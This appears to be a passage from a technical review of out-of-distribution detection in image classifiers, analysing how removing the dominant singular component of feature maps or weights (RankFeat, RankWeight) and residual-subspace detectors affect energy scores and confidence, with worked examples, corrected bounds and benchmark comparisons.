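X = s_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ + s_2 u_2 v_2ᵀ + …

with the singular values s_i in descending order. Each u_i is a channel pattern, a vector of length 1 with one entry per channel. Each v_i is a spatial pattern, a vector of length 1 with one entry per position. Song and colleagues decompose every image separately, so u_1 can point in a different direction for each image.

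For a whole dataset, the matrix contains pooled feature vectors instead. *Exploring the Common Principal Subspace of Deep Features in Neural Networks* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) decomposed such matrices for ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The first piece accounted for more than 50% of the sum of squared singular values and the second for less than 10%.

Papers on dominant weights examine different layers. Song, Wang and Sebe (2023), in *RankFeat&RankWeight*, removed the leading piece from the last convolution, which helps produce the feature map. Shinohara and Aizawa (2026), in *Rank-1 Weight-Corrected Trainable Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared several layers and got their best results by adjusting the leading piece of the classification layer.

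The average feature vector is usually far from zero. *A simple and effective postprocessing method for image classification* (2019) measured its length for five kinds of image features, including those of a VGG network and a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The average was between one sixth and one half as long as a typical feature vector.

### The logits as a sum over pieces

The leading piece of a feature map has the most direct link to the logits of a particular image. Let P be the number of positions and m a vector of P entries, each equal to 1/P. Multiplying X by m averages every channel over the positions, so the pooled feature vector is h = Xm. Inserting the SVD gives

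h = s_1 (v_1·m) u_1 + s_2 (v_2·m) u_2 + …

and the last layer turns this into the list of logits

z = sum over i of s_i (v_i·m) W u_i + b

Here v_i·m is the average entry of the i-th spatial pattern, and W u_i lists the dot products of the i-th channel pattern with all the class vectors. A piece with a large singular value can therefore have little effect on the logits if its spatial pattern averages to nearly zero or its channel pattern is nearly perpendicular to the class vectors. The formula applies only to the last feature map. The layers between an earlier stage and the logits are not linear, so the logits are not a sum of separate contributions from the pieces of that stage's SVD.

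The spatial patterns limit how much the pieces can contribute together. A complete set of them forms a perpendicular basis for vectors with P entries, so the squares of their averages add up to the squared length of m:

(v_1·m)² + (v_2·m)² + … = 1/P

A spatial pattern can average at most 1/√P, which is 1/7 for 49 positions, and only a flat pattern reaches this limit. If the first pattern is flat, all the others average to zero, so the first piece alone determines h. The pooled feature vector can never be longer than s_1/√P.

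Song and colleagues use the same formula to derive an upper bound on the energy score, but their bound contains a factor of 1/P where this argument gives 1/√P. For example, a map with one channel and the value 2 at all four positions has a singular value of 4 and a pooled value of 2, which is 4/√4, not 4/4. For 49 positions, the corrected term is seven times as large as theirs. Removing a larger s_1 still lowers the bound by more, as they argue, but a lower upper bound does not guarantee a lower score, and they do not claim that it does.

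### Why the first piece survives averaging

The first spatial pattern v_1 is the vector v of length 1 that makes Xv longest. After a ReLU, X has no negative entries. Suppose that v has entries of both signs, and replace each negative entry with its absolute value. The length of v stays at 1. No entry of Xv gets smaller in absolute value, because terms that used to cancel now add up. The longest Xv is therefore available from a vector without negative entries, and v_1 can be chosen that way. The channel pattern u_1 equals X v_1 divided by s_1, so it has no negative entries either. (Reversing the signs of both u_1 and v_1 gives the same piece.)

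The entries of a non-negative vector of length 1 add up to at least 1 and at most √P, so their average, v_1·m, is between 1/P and 1/√P. For 49 positions, that is between 0.020 and 0.143. Because the average is always positive, pooling can weaken the first piece but cannot cancel it.

Every later spatial pattern is perpendicular to v_1. If all entries of v_1 are positive, each later pattern must therefore have both positive and negative entries, which partly cancel in its average. The squared averages of all the patterns sum to 1/P, so the more even v_1 is, the less remains for the others. For example, if v_1 averages 0.12, it accounts for 71% of that total, leaving 29% for all the later patterns combined.

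If v_1 is zero at some positions, a later pattern can have a single sign if it is nonzero only at those positions. Like the first pattern, it then does not cancel out when averaged. The argument also requires a non-negative feature map, so it does not cover networks such as ConvNeXt, whose last feature map can contain negative values.

### A uniform texture and a divided image

Two small feature maps with 2 channels and 4 positions illustrate the effect. In the first, both channels respond equally everywhere, as they might to a uniform texture:

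- channel 1: (2, 2, 2, 2)
- channel 2: (1, 1, 1, 1)

In the second, each channel responds in its own half of the image:

- channel 1: (2.24, 2.24, 0, 0)
- channel 2: (0, 0, 2.24, 2.24)

| | Uniform texture | Divided image |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared activations | 20 | 20 |
| Singular values | 4.47 and 0 | 3.16 and 3.16 |
| Pooled feature vector | (2, 1) | (1.12, 1.12) |
| Length after pooling | 2.24 | 1.58 |

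The texture has a single piece, with spatial pattern (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). This averages 0.5, so the pooled length is 4.47 × 0.5 = 2.24. The divided image has two pieces, with patterns (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.71, 0.71). Each averages 0.354 and contributes 3.16 × 0.354 = 1.12 along its own channel. These contributions are perpendicular, so the pooled length is only 1.58.

The pooled vectors also differ in direction, which affects confidence. We can isolate the effect of length by changing the values in the divided image to 2.83 for channel 1 and 1.41 for channel 2. The sum of squares is still 20 and the pooled length is still 1.58, but the pooled vector is now (1.41, 0.71), which has the same direction as the texture's. With two classes, class vectors (3, 0) and (0, 3), and no biases, the classifier's confidence is 0.95 for the texture and 0.89 for the divided image. If each of k channels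 responded in its own share of the image, the pooled vector would be shorter than the texture's by a factor of √k.

This example may help explain why texture-like images can score high, but it is only an illustration. It assumes that both images have the same total energy (the sum of squared activations), whereas a real texture may activate the channels weakly. A familiar object that fills the frame can also produce a nearly uniform map. The example is consistent with measurements by Song and colleagues, in which the first piece held 42% of the energy for texture photographs and 29% for ImageNet photographs.

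The singular values also do not depend on where the channels respond. Shuffling the positions only reorders the entries of each spatial pattern, so a checkerboard of the two channels would have the same singular values as the divided image. The texture is special because every position has the same mix of channels at the same strength.

When two singular values are equal, the division into pieces is not unique. For the original divided image, the patterns (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) also work. With this choice, the flat pattern accounts for the whole pooled vector. The logits are the same either way, so the first piece has no well-defined share of them. In a real feature map with nearly equal singular values, small changes to the image can change which pattern comes first.

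A dominant first piece also does not imply high confidence. A uniform map with both channels at 1.12 has one non-zero singular value, 3.16, but the same pooled vector as the divided image. The network therefore gives both maps the same confidence, even though the divided image's map has two pieces of equal size. So singular values give a detector information that the logits do not contain.

### When the directions coincide

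Each feature map can have a dominant direction even when the dataset has none. Suppose each of ten classes has its own channel, and an image activates only the channel of its class. Every feature map then consists of a single piece, but the matrix of pooled vectors has ten equal singular values if the classes are equally common and activate their channels equally strongly. Conversely, if every image had the feature map of the divided image, each map would have two equal pieces, but all pooled vectors would be identical and a single direction would account for the whole dataset. The two kinds of dominance coincide when the same channel pattern is dominant in most images and remains after pooling.

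*Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (Shu, 2026) shows how much the choice of matrix can matter in convolutional networks. Shu traces the signal of each last-stage channel back to the pixels, producing one reconstructed picture per channel, and then decomposes each image's set of pictures. The table shows how much of the energy the leading component held.

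| Pictures decomposed | Birds, ConvNeXt | Pets, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| As they are | 77.4% | 95.9% |
| After subtracting the average picture | 13.4% | 24.1% |
| Strongest randomised control, after subtraction | 14.7% | 20.1% |

Most of the dominance came from content the channels shared. After Shu subtracted it, the leading piece was no larger than in the strongest control for birds and only slightly larger for pets. The leading share also depended on the order of averaging, and was only 20.9% when Shu averaged the matrices of dot products between channel pictures over many images before decomposing them. These percentages describe reconstructed pictures and do not carry over to feature maps, but analyzing feature maps involves the same choices about whether to subtract shared content and when to average.

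For a dataset, the relation between the principal direction and the average feature is exact:

average of h hᵀ = μ_G μ_Gᵀ + covariance of the features

Without mean subtraction, the matrix on the left determines the principal directions. The average feature μ_G adds a rank-one term to this matrix, which can pull the leading direction toward μ_G. Subtracting the mean removes that term and leaves only the directions in which image features differ.

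This could explain the result of Liu, Xiong and colleagues, who don't describe subtracting the mean. In a fully collapsed network with equally long class means, μ_G would be one principal direction, and the C − 1 dimensions of the simplex would share the remaining energy equally. If μ_G accounted for 55% of the energy in a CIFAR-10 network, the other nine directions would account for 5% each, which fits a first component above 50% and a second below 10%. However, this would require the average feature to be about 0.74 times as long as a typical feature vector. *A simple and effective postprocessing method for image classification* found at most half, or no more than a quarter of the energy. The networks may differ, or something other than the average may dominate. Repeating the decomposition after subtracting the mean would show whether the average is the dominant direction.

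The leading direction of the last-layer weights is related to the centred features. Under self-duality, the matrix of class vectors and the matrix of centred class means have the same principal directions. In a complete simplex, none of these directions is stronger than the others. If the simplex is incomplete, for example because vehicles and animals form two groups, the contrast between those groups can become the leading direction of both matrices.

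In a fully collapsed network whose class means have equal length, the average feature μ_G is perpendicular to every centred class mean and therefore to every class vector. The largest direction in the raw features could then have no effect on any logit.

### Raising the energy score without raising confidence

Whether a dominant direction causes overconfidence depends on how it affects the classes relative to one another. With the formula for the logits, the contribution of piece i to the lead of class c over class k is

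s_i (v_i·m) (w_c − w_k)·u_i

If a channel pattern has the same dot product with every class vector, this is zero for every pair of classes, however large s_i is. The piece then adds the same amount to every logit, which raises the energy score but not the confidence.

In the three-class example, the original feature vector has length 3 and gives class 1 a confidence of 0.851. If we add a third feature, perpendicular to the other two, with an activation of 10, it accounts for 92% of the new vector's squared length, so it is dominant. Its effect on confidence depends on the weights that the last layer gives it.

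| Weight of the third feature | Energy score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for every class | 2.46 | 0.851 |
| 0.5 for every class | 7.46 | 0.851 |
| 0.5 for class 1, 0 for the others | 7.30 | 0.999 |

The feature vector is the same in all three rows. In the second row, removing the dominant feature would lower the energy score by 5 but leave the confidence unchanged. So if energy-based detection improves after such a removal, that doesn't prove the direction caused overconfidence. The energy score and the confidence have to be measured separately.

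*E-LANG* (2022), which chooses between a small, fast language model and a large one for each input, favours the energy score over confidence. Inputs that suit the small model tend to have both a higher energy score and a higher top logit. The logarithm of the confidence is the top logit minus the energy score, so these increases partly cancel.

The second row is possible only if the class vectors do not sum to zero. If they do, the changes that any feature makes to the logits also sum to zero, so an equal change for every class must be zero. SGD with weight decay drives the sum toward zero, so in a network trained this way, a direction that cannot affect the confidence has almost no effect on the energy score either. AdamW can leave a large common component in the class vectors, and an unfamiliar image with a large feature in that direction could then get a high energy score without extra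 confidence. Directions that cannot change the probabilities make up the residual subspace, which a later section covers.

The leading direction of the weights in Shinohara and Aizawa's experiments is probably mostly a contrast between classes, not a component common to all of them. They trained their networks using SGD with a learning rate of 0.1, momentum of 0.9 and a weight decay of 0.0001. With about 390 steps per epoch, and with the decay included in the gradient, only about 2% of the initial sum of the class vectors, and so of their common component, would remain after 100 epochs. Unlike a common component, a contrast between classes affects confidence, which may be why adjusting the leading direction can help confidence-based detection as well as energy-based detection.

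Weights of opposite sign can also cancel a component that many channels share. Shu combined the channel pictures for bird photographs using the weights of the correct class. The channels with positive weights alone put 42.5% of their energy on the bird, and so did those with negative weights. Their signed sum put 72.2% there, because much of the shared scene cancelled. This is a sum of reconstructed pictures, so it does not measure the logits directly. But the last layer applies the same signed weights to pooled activations, so a pattern that is strong in every channel can cancel there too.

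## What happens when the dominant direction is removed

The last layer can cancel or ignore even a very large piece of a feature map, so singular values alone cannot show that a dominant piece makes a classifier overconfident. A more direct test is to take the piece out and see how the network's scores change. Song and colleagues ran this test in 2022 and concluded that the leading piece largely determines what a network predicts on OOD images. Their argument rests on three claims:

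- The feature maps of OOD images have a larger leading singular value than those of familiar images.
- The network's predictions on OOD images depend mostly on the leading piece.
- Removing that piece lowers the scores of OOD images more than those of familiar ones.

All three could be true even if the leading piece has no special role, for example if removing some other part of the map had the same effect.

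### How RankFeat works

RankFeat needs no retraining and no OOD examples. It processes each image separately:

1. Run the network up to the end of a chosen stage and arrange the output as a matrix X, with one row per channel and one column per position.
2. Find the largest singular value s_1, with its channel pattern u_1 and spatial pattern v_1.
3. Subtract the leading piece: X' = X − s_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ.
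4. Pass X' through the remaining layers and compute the energy score of the resulting logits.

Removing the dominant direction requires only the leading singular component of X, so a full SVD is unnecessary. Power iteration finds this component by multiplying a random starting vector by X and its transpose in turn, rescaling the result to length 1 each time. Using 20 rounds of power iteration instead of a full SVD changed the average FPR95 by less than 0.1 percentage points and cut the time per image from 18.0 to 9.2 milliseconds.

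The two small feature maps from the previous section illustrate the effect. One is a uniform texture, and the other is a divided image whose two channels respond in different halves, at 2.83 and 1.41. The class vectors are (3, 0) and (0, 3), with no biases.

| | Uniform texture | Divided image |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score before removal | 6.05 | 4.36 |
| Energy score after removal | 0.69 | 2.23 |
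| Confidence before removal | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Confidence after removal | 0.50 | 0.89 |

The texture consists of a single piece, so removing the dominant direction leaves nothing of it, and its energy score drops below the divided image's. The divided image keeps its second piece. Its confidence stays at 0.89, but its predicted class switches from 1 to 2.

Removing the dominant direction corrects the ranking if the texture is unfamiliar and the divided image is familiar. But a familiar object that fills the frame could produce the uniform map, and an unfamiliar scene could produce the divided one. Removal would then reverse a correct ranking. RankFeat therefore depends on familiar images having more varied feature maps than unfamiliar ones.

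### The size of the leading singular value

Song and colleagues tested RankFeat mainly on a 101-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. For ImageNet photographs, the first piece held 28.6% of the feature map's energy on average. It held more for the four OOD datasets: 35.2% for Places and 35.8% for SUN (both collections of scenes), 38.7% for iNaturalist, and 42.2% for Textures.

They also found that the remaining singular values were about equally large for familiar and OOD images. If so, the shares imply that the leading singular value was roughly 16% larger for Places and 35% larger for Textures than for ImageNet. These estimates are rough because they treat averages over many images as if they described a single image.

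The gap comes from training. In a network with random weights, familiar and OOD images had similar singular values, so the OOD photographs are probably not just more uniform in their pixels. The gap grew with the number of training steps. Song and colleagues conjecture that a trained network finds many patterns in a familiar image, which spreads the energy over many pieces, and fewer patterns in an OOD image.

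They also compared the feature maps with random matrices, whose eigenvalues follow the Marchenko–Pastur distribution. Before removal, the last-stage maps for familiar and OOD images were about equally far from this distribution, with divergences of 18.4 and 18.2. Removing the first piece reduced the divergence to 17.1 for familiar images and 15.8 for OOD images. OOD maps therefore seem to contain somewhat less structure outside their first piece, although both kinds remain far from random.

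The first claim thus holds for this network, but the larger singular values did not give OOD images higher energy scores. The ordinary energy score had an average AUROC of 82.7%, so a familiar image had a higher score than an OOD image in about five of six comparisons. The leading piece of an OOD map must usually contribute less to the top logit, relative to its size, than the leading piece of a familiar image's map. Averaging may shrink its spatial pattern more, or its channel pattern may match the class vectors less well.

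### Changed predictions

Removing the dominant direction changed the predicted class for most out-of-distribution (OOD) images but not for most in-distribution images. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that the dominant direction largely determines overconfident predictions.

There are two other reasons to expect this result. Removing the dominant direction takes away 42% of the energy of an average texture map but only 29% of an average ImageNet map, so it changes the OOD maps more. OOD images also tend to have a smaller lead for the top class, which makes their predictions easier to overturn. A change to the feature map that reduces the lead by 5 will overturn a prediction with a lead of 3 but not one with a lead of 10, whichever part of the map the change came from.

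A change in the predicted class also doesn't imply lower confidence, as the divided image shows. Song and colleagues report that removing the dominant direction lowered softmax probabilities more for iNaturalist images than for ImageNet images, and that most OOD predictions ended up below 0.1. These probabilities are their most direct evidence about confidence, since their main results use the energy score, which can fall while confidence stays the same.

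### Detection after removal

The table gives averages over the four OOD datasets for the 101-layer ResNet. Block 3 and Block 4 are its last two stages.

| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 77.0% | 79.3% |
| Energy score | 71.0% | 82.7% |
| Energy score with ReAct | 57.7% | 86.7% |
| RankFeat at Block 4 | 39.7% | 87.8% |
| RankFeat at Block 3 | 45.8% | 90.8% |
| RankFeat, averaging the logits from both | 36.8% | 92.2% |

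RankFeat also reduced the FPR95 of the energy score from 67.7% to 51.9% on SqueezeNet, a very small convolutional network, and from 61.7% to 51.6% on a vision transformer. It did not help at the first two stages of the ResNet, where the FPR95 was 76.7% and 73.2%.

RankFeat gave a higher AUROC at Block 3 than at Block 4, although a stage of nonlinear layers separates Block 3 from the logits. The geometry of the last layer therefore cannot fully explain why RankFeat works.

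On some datasets, removing the dominant direction at Block 4 lowered both FPR95 and AUROC. On iNaturalist, FPR95 fell from 64.9% to 46.5%, but AUROC fell from 88.5% to 81.5%, below the 87.6% for plain confidence. Song and colleagues also tested four groups of organisms from a collection called Species. Removal gave an average AUROC of 74.2%, compared with 81.4% for confidence and 84.0% for the energy score. For molluscs, removal gave an AUROC of 59.9%.

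The two measures can disagree because FPR95 depends only on how many OOD images pass the threshold, while AUROC also depends on how high they score. On iNaturalist, removal pushed more OOD images below the threshold, but those that still passed were much harder to tell from familiar images. With the ordinary energy score, OOD images that passed scored below 82–85% of familiar images on average. After removal, the average was 60–66%.

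### Keeping only the first piece

Song and colleagues also tried the opposite, discarding everything except the first piece. If that piece is what gives OOD images their high scores, detection should get worse. Instead, the average FPR95 fell from 71.0% to 58.5%, close to the result for ReAct. The AUROC for each dataset helps explain why:

| OOD dataset | Whole map | First piece only | First piece removed |
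|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 88.5% | 91.9% | 81.5% |
| SUN | 85.3% | 84.6% | 92.2% |
| Places | 81.4% | 79.8% | 88.3% |
| Textures | 75.8% | 88.9% | 89.3% |

Every value in the middle column is far above 50%, so the dominant piece alone usually gives familiar images higher scores than OOD images. On iNaturalist, it separated familiar from OOD images better than the whole map did, and removing it discarded useful information. On the two scene datasets, the rest of the map worked better as a detector. Whether the dominant piece helps or harms detection therefore depends on the OOD images.

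For textures, each part alone did better than the whole map. This is possible because the two parts of a map can raise the logits of different classes. Suppose the first part of a familiar image's map contributes 6 to the logit of class 1, and the rest contributes 6 to class 2, while the two parts of a texture's map each contribute 4 to class 1. On the whole map, the texture has the higher energy score, 8.0 against 6.7, because both of its parts add to the same logit. Removing either part would correct the ranking, since the familiar image would then score about 6.0 and the texture about 4.0.

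Removing more pieces made detection worse. Average FPR95 rose from 39.7% to 57.9% when Song and colleagues removed the first two pieces, and to 61.9% when they removed three. They note that only the first singular value differed clearly between familiar and OOD images. Once the first piece is gone, the later ones evidently contain much of what separates the two groups.

### A corrected upper bound

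Song and colleagues support their experiments with an upper bound on the RankFeat score. For a last feature map with P positions and a classifier with C classes, it is

score < (1/P) (s_2 + s_3 + …) ‖W‖ + max |b_k| + log C

where ‖W‖ is the largest sum of absolute weights in any class vector. They argue that subtracting a larger s_1 lowers the bound by more, so removal should affect OOD images more strongly.

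As the previous section explained, the factor should be 1/√P, the largest average that a spatial pattern can have.

A small map breaks the printed bound. Let channel 1 be (3, 3, 0, 0) and channel 2 be (0, 0, 2, 2), and let the class vectors be (0, 10) and (0, 0), without biases. Removing the first piece deletes channel 1 and leaves a singular value of 2.83. The pooled vector is (0, 1), the logits are 10 and 0, and the energy score is 10.0. The printed bound is 2.83 × 10 / 4 + log 2 = 7.8. With the correct factor, the bound becomes

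score < (1/√P) (s_2 + s_3 + …) ‖W‖ + max |b_k| + log C

which is 14.8 for this map. Song and colleagues used images of 480 × 480 pixels, which a standard ResNet reduces to 15 × 15 positions in the last stage. For maps of that size, the corrected first term is 15 times the printed one.

A shorter argument gives a tighter bound. After removal, the largest singular value of the map is s_2, so the pooled feature vector can be no longer than s_2/√P. A dot product is at most the product of the two lengths, and therefore

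score ≤ (s_2/√P) · max |w_k| + max |b_k| + log C

None of these bounds contains s_1. The remaining singular values were about equally large for familiar and OOD images, so the bounds after removal are about the same for both groups. They cannot explain why the two groups' scores differ after removal, and detection depends on that difference.

Removal lowers the limit more for an image with a larger s_1. But if an image has a score of 5 and its limit drops from 100 to 60, the score may fall, stay the same or rise. Showing that the first piece causes high scores requires measuring its contribution to the logits of individual images.

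Song and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain ReAct, which clips large activations. In their bound for ReAct, clipping subtracts a term that grows with s_1, and they conclude that both methods work by limiting the influence of the leading singular value. However, the term is zero unless s_1/√(CP) exceeds the clipping limit (C here is the number of channels). This ratio is never larger than the root-mean-square activation of the map, and ReAct sets its limit above 90% of activations on familiar images, so the term may be zero for many images that clipping affects.

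### Independent benchmark results

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) provides a common benchmark for detection methods. *RankOOD* (Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues, 2025) includes RankFeat among the baselines for its method, which trains a network to rank the classes consistently. Its baseline figures appear to come from OpenOOD, so the two papers count as one replication. The table gives average AUROCs for 18-layer ResNets over three training runs.

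| Training images | Near-OOD, energy | Near-OOD, RankFeat | Far-OOD, energy | Far-OOD, RankFeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.6% | 79.5% | 91.2% | 75.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.9% | 61.9% | 79.8% | 67.1% |
| ImageNet-200 | 82.5% | 56.9% | 90.9% | 38.2% |

RankFeat had a lower AUROC than the plain energy score in all six comparisons. On far-OOD images for ImageNet-200, its FPR95 was 97.7% and its AUROC was below 50%, which means that OOD images usually scored higher than familiar ones. Its AUROC on Textures was 29.1%, compared with 89.3% in the original experiments, where Textures had been among its clearest successes.

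In their own tests on CIFAR-100, Song and colleagues had found that RankFeat raised the average AUROC from 63.4% to 87.4% with a 56-layer ResNet. But they had pretrained that network on ImageNet before fine-tuning it on CIFAR-100, and the plain energy score worked unusually badly on it. For textures, the energy score's AUROC was 52.7%, barely better than chance, compared with 78.4% in the benchmark. RankFeat reached 91.3% on textures in the original test and 69.4% in the benchmark. Part of the original gain may therefore be due to the energy score's poor performance on that network.

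The averaging step may be one reason for the reversal. When the first spatial pattern is nearly flat, the first piece supplies almost the whole pooled vector, so removing it erases most of the network's information about the image. This would lower the scores of familiar images the most in a network where objects activate the whole feature map evenly. The effect might be more likely in small networks with few positions, but the benchmark reports no singular values that could confirm this.

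The benchmark results rule out the general claim that removing the dominant direction lowers scores on OOD inputs more than on familiar ones, because the opposite happened on ImageNet-200. They do not refute the original measurements on the 101-layer ResNet.

### Removing the leading piece of the weights

In their 2023 follow-up, Song and colleagues applied the same idea to weights. RankWeight removes the leading piece from a deep layer's weight matrix once and uses the edited network for every image, whereas RankFeat subtracts a different piece for each image.

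The effect is easiest to follow in the last layer. Let σ be the largest singular value of the class-vector matrix W, a its pattern over classes, and d its direction in feature space. Removing this piece subtracts σ a_k (d·h) from the logit of class k, so the lead of class c over class k changes by

−σ (a_c − a_k) (d·h)

The change is large for images whose features point strongly along d, but only between classes with different values of a. If the features of OOD images point along d more than those of familiar images do, removing d could reduce overconfidence. But if d separates important groups of known classes, removing it also destroys information about familiar images.

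Shinohara and Aizawa tested RankWeight on a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100. They combined it with trainable weight averaging, which saves the network after many training epochs and learns how much of each saved version to include in the final weights. Their extension gives the leading piece of each saved weight matrix its own coefficient. The final weights are

θ = sum over saved versions m of (α_m θ_m − β_m r_m)

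where θ_m contains all the weights of version m, and r_m contains only the leading piece of the chosen layer, with zeros elsewhere. Training on familiar images sets both coefficients, so the network can shrink the leading piece, keep it or even strengthen it.

Each cell of the table gives the AUROC of the plain energy score, followed by that of RankWeight.

| Final training | House numbers | Textures | Places |
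|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.8% → 77.8% | 76.9% → 65.3% | 75.0% → 71.6% |
| Weight averaging | 83.5% → 74.7% | 71.2% → 63.9% | 74.2% → 72.8% |
| Weight averaging with correction | 88.4% → 88.3% | 76.2% → 73.0% | 76.1% → 73.3% |

Removing the dominant direction outright lowered AUROC in all nine cases. The learned correction did better, raising the energy score's AUROC on house numbers from 83.5% with weight averaging to 88.4%, and classification accuracy from 72.6% to 75.0%. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, its AUROC was 3.6 points higher on house numbers and slightly lower on textures.

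Removing the rest of the leading component from the corrected network lowered its score on house numbers by only 0.1 points. The small drop is consistent with training having already shrunk that component, but other changes to the network could also explain it.

The correction worked best in the last layer. When Shinohara and Aizawa applied it to the last convolutional stage instead, AUROC on house numbers was 86.9%. When they applied it to all convolutional layers, AUROC was 80.5%, lower than with no correction. This fits the idea that directions close to the output matter most. However, they made this comparison only on house numbers, which was also one of the three test datasets.

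Mahalanobis detection, which measures how far a feature vector is from the class means, got much worse. Its AUROC on house numbers fell from 84.1% to 66.3%. The detector uses the features that enter the last layer, and the correction terms change only that layer's weights, so those terms alone could not have affected its result. Training must also have chosen different proportions α_m of the saved versions, which changed the earlier layers. The improvement in the energy score therefore cannot be credited to the leading piece alone.

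Shinohara and Aizawa also tested the correction on a VGG network and a wide ResNet. Across the three architectures and three OOD datasets, the energy score had a higher AUROC with the correction than with ordinary fine-tuning in seven of nine cases, but the confidence score did in only four. The evidence that the correction reduces overconfidence is therefore weaker than the evidence that it improves energy-based detection.

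### Removing the features with the largest gradients

Gu, Qiao and Li (2025), in *Gradient Short-Circuit*, remove individual features instead of a singular direction. They assume that high confidence on an OOD image usually depends on a small number of features. For each image, they compute the gradient of the top logit with respect to the features, set the 5% of features with the largest gradients to zero, and calculate the energy score from the new logits.

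If the edited features are the pooled vector h, this gradient is the class vector of the predicted class, because the last layer is linear. The method then removes the same features from every image assigned to that class, familiar or OOD. It can still separate the two groups if OOD images depend more on the features with the largest weights.

To check whether the choice of features matters, Gu and colleagues also removed 5% at random and the 5% with the smallest gradients. They used a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 and averaged the results over six OOD datasets.

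| Features removed | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None (energy score) | 68.5% | 81.2% |
| Smallest gradients | 62.2% | 83.4% |
| Random | 45.3% | 88.7% |
| Largest gradients | 25.8% | 93.0% |

The choice of which features to remove mattered, but removing features at random achieved more than half of the reduction in FPR95. Removing the features with the largest gradients lowered classification accuracy only from 77.4% to 76.9%.

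Some of the paper's numbers are questionable. For each of six baseline methods, it reports identical results for MobileNetV2 and ResNet-50, which two different networks would not produce. In another variant, Gu and colleagues subtract the features' component along the gradient. If they did this at the pooled vector, the predicted class's logit would fall to its bias on every image and most predictions should change, yet they report 77.0% accuracy. It is therefore unclear exactly which features they edited.

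The paper doesn't compare its method with RankFeat, and a set of heavily weighted features is different from the leading piece of a feature map. But the random control is relevant to both methods. Song and colleagues removed the first piece alone or with the next one or two, but they did not remove the second piece alone or subtract a random piece with as much energy as the first. If either change improved detection as much as RankFeat does, the benefit would come from disturbing the feature map rather than from the first piece's dominance.

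## The feature directions that the classifier ignores

Removing a dominant direction tests whether a large component of the features raises confidence. A competing explanation is that overconfidence arises because the last layer ignores some feature directions. An unfamiliar image may have a feature vector far from those of all training images, but if the difference lies in the ignored directions, it cannot lower the confidence.

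### At most C − 1 directions affect the softmax

Only differences between class vectors enter the softmax. Take the last class, C, as a reference and define

a_k = w_k − w_C for k = 1, …, C − 1

Any difference w_j − w_k equals a_j − a_k (with a_C = 0), so the C − 1 numbers a_k·h determine the ratio of any two probabilities. Since the probabilities add up to 1, these numbers also determine each probability.

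Adding a vector v to h changes none of the C − 1 numbers, and therefore none of the probabilities, if v is perpendicular to every a_k. Otherwise, at least one ratio p_k / p_C changes. The vectors a_k therefore span the class subspace, which has at most C − 1 dimensions. With d features, the residual subspace, which the classifier ignores, has at least d − (C − 1) dimensions. That is at least 503 dimensions for a network with 512 features and 10 classes, and at least 1,049 for one with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes.

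The 1,048 directions counted in the first section leave every logit unchanged. One more direction raises all logits equally, which changes the energy score but not the confidence. Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025), in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call it the softmax-invariant direction. They found that in many trained networks it almost coincides with the feature direction for the smallest non-zero singular value of the class-vector matrix. This is consistent with weight decay, which shrinks the sum of the class vectors. If the sum reaches zero, 1,049 directions leave every logit unchanged.

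The share of the feature space that the classifier ignores depends strongly on the number of classes. If a feature vector moves in a random direction, the residual subspace contains on average 98% of the squared displacement in the 10-class network and 51% in the 1,000-class network.

### Two images with the same confidence

Suppose a 10-class network with 512 features receives a photograph of a cat, and the cat logit is 8 higher than each of the others, so the confidence is 0.997. In the residual subspace, this photograph and all the training images lie within a distance of 1 from a common point.

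A second image, of a woven fabric, has the same nine coordinates in the class subspace, but its residual part is 20 away from the common point. It also gets a confidence of 0.997 for "cat", although its feature vector is at least 19 away from that of every training image. If the difference in the residual part leaves the logits unchanged, the energy score is the same too. The 512 features contain clear evidence that the fabric is unfamiliar, but the last layer discards it.

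The training loss does little to prevent this. Its push on h equals

p_1 (w_y − w_1) + … + p_C (w_y − w_C)

which is a combination of differences between class vectors and so lies in the class subspace. Zöngür and colleagues infer that in the ignored directions, a trained network still behaves much like a random one. That goes too far, because the earlier layers produce both parts of the feature vector from the same filters, and changing those filters to improve one part also changes the other. Under complete neural collapse, all training images even end up with the same residual part.

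The residual parts of unfamiliar images may remain scattered, in which case a detector that measures the residual part can find these images. The network may instead compress unfamiliar images as it compresses the training images, which removes the evidence before the last layer. Some of the methods below rely on the first outcome, and some of the 2026 studies warn of the second.

### Detectors that measure the ignored part

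Zöngür and colleagues trace the idea to a 2020 method by Cook, Zare and Gader, which measures how much of a feature vector lies in the directions that leave all logits unchanged. ViM (2022), short for virtual-logit matching, made the approach better known. It finds the directions along which the training features vary most and takes the length of whatever lies outside them, |r|. This length, multiplied by a constant α, serves as the logit of an imaginary extra class. Ranking images by the probability of that class is equivalent to using the novelty score

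α |r| − energy score

so an image looks unfamiliar if it has a large residual part, small logits or both.

Zöngür and colleagues compared ViM with the energy score on an ImageNet ResNet-50. ViM had a higher AUROC on Textures (96.8% against 86.0%) but a lower one on iNaturalist (87.4% against 90.0%), and over four datasets the two were nearly equal. ViM's residual differs from the residual subspace of the proof, because ViM selects the directions along which the training features vary least, whether or not the last layer ignores them.

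Zöngür and colleagues instead use the class vectors, applying a singular value decomposition to the last-layer weight matrix. They split the feature directions into a "decisive" group with large singular values and an "insignificant" group with small or zero singular values. They choose the cutoff so that the two parts of a training image's feature vector are equally long on average. The insignificant group therefore includes some directions that weakly affect the logits.

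An image's score is the average cosine between one part of its feature vector and the same part of the feature vectors of the most similar training images. The table shows the AUROC of this score on the ImageNet ResNet-50 for different parts of the vector.

| Part of the feature vector | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive | 70.2% | 76.3% |
| Whole vector | 71.8% | 87.8% |
| Insignificant | 67.5% | 92.7% |
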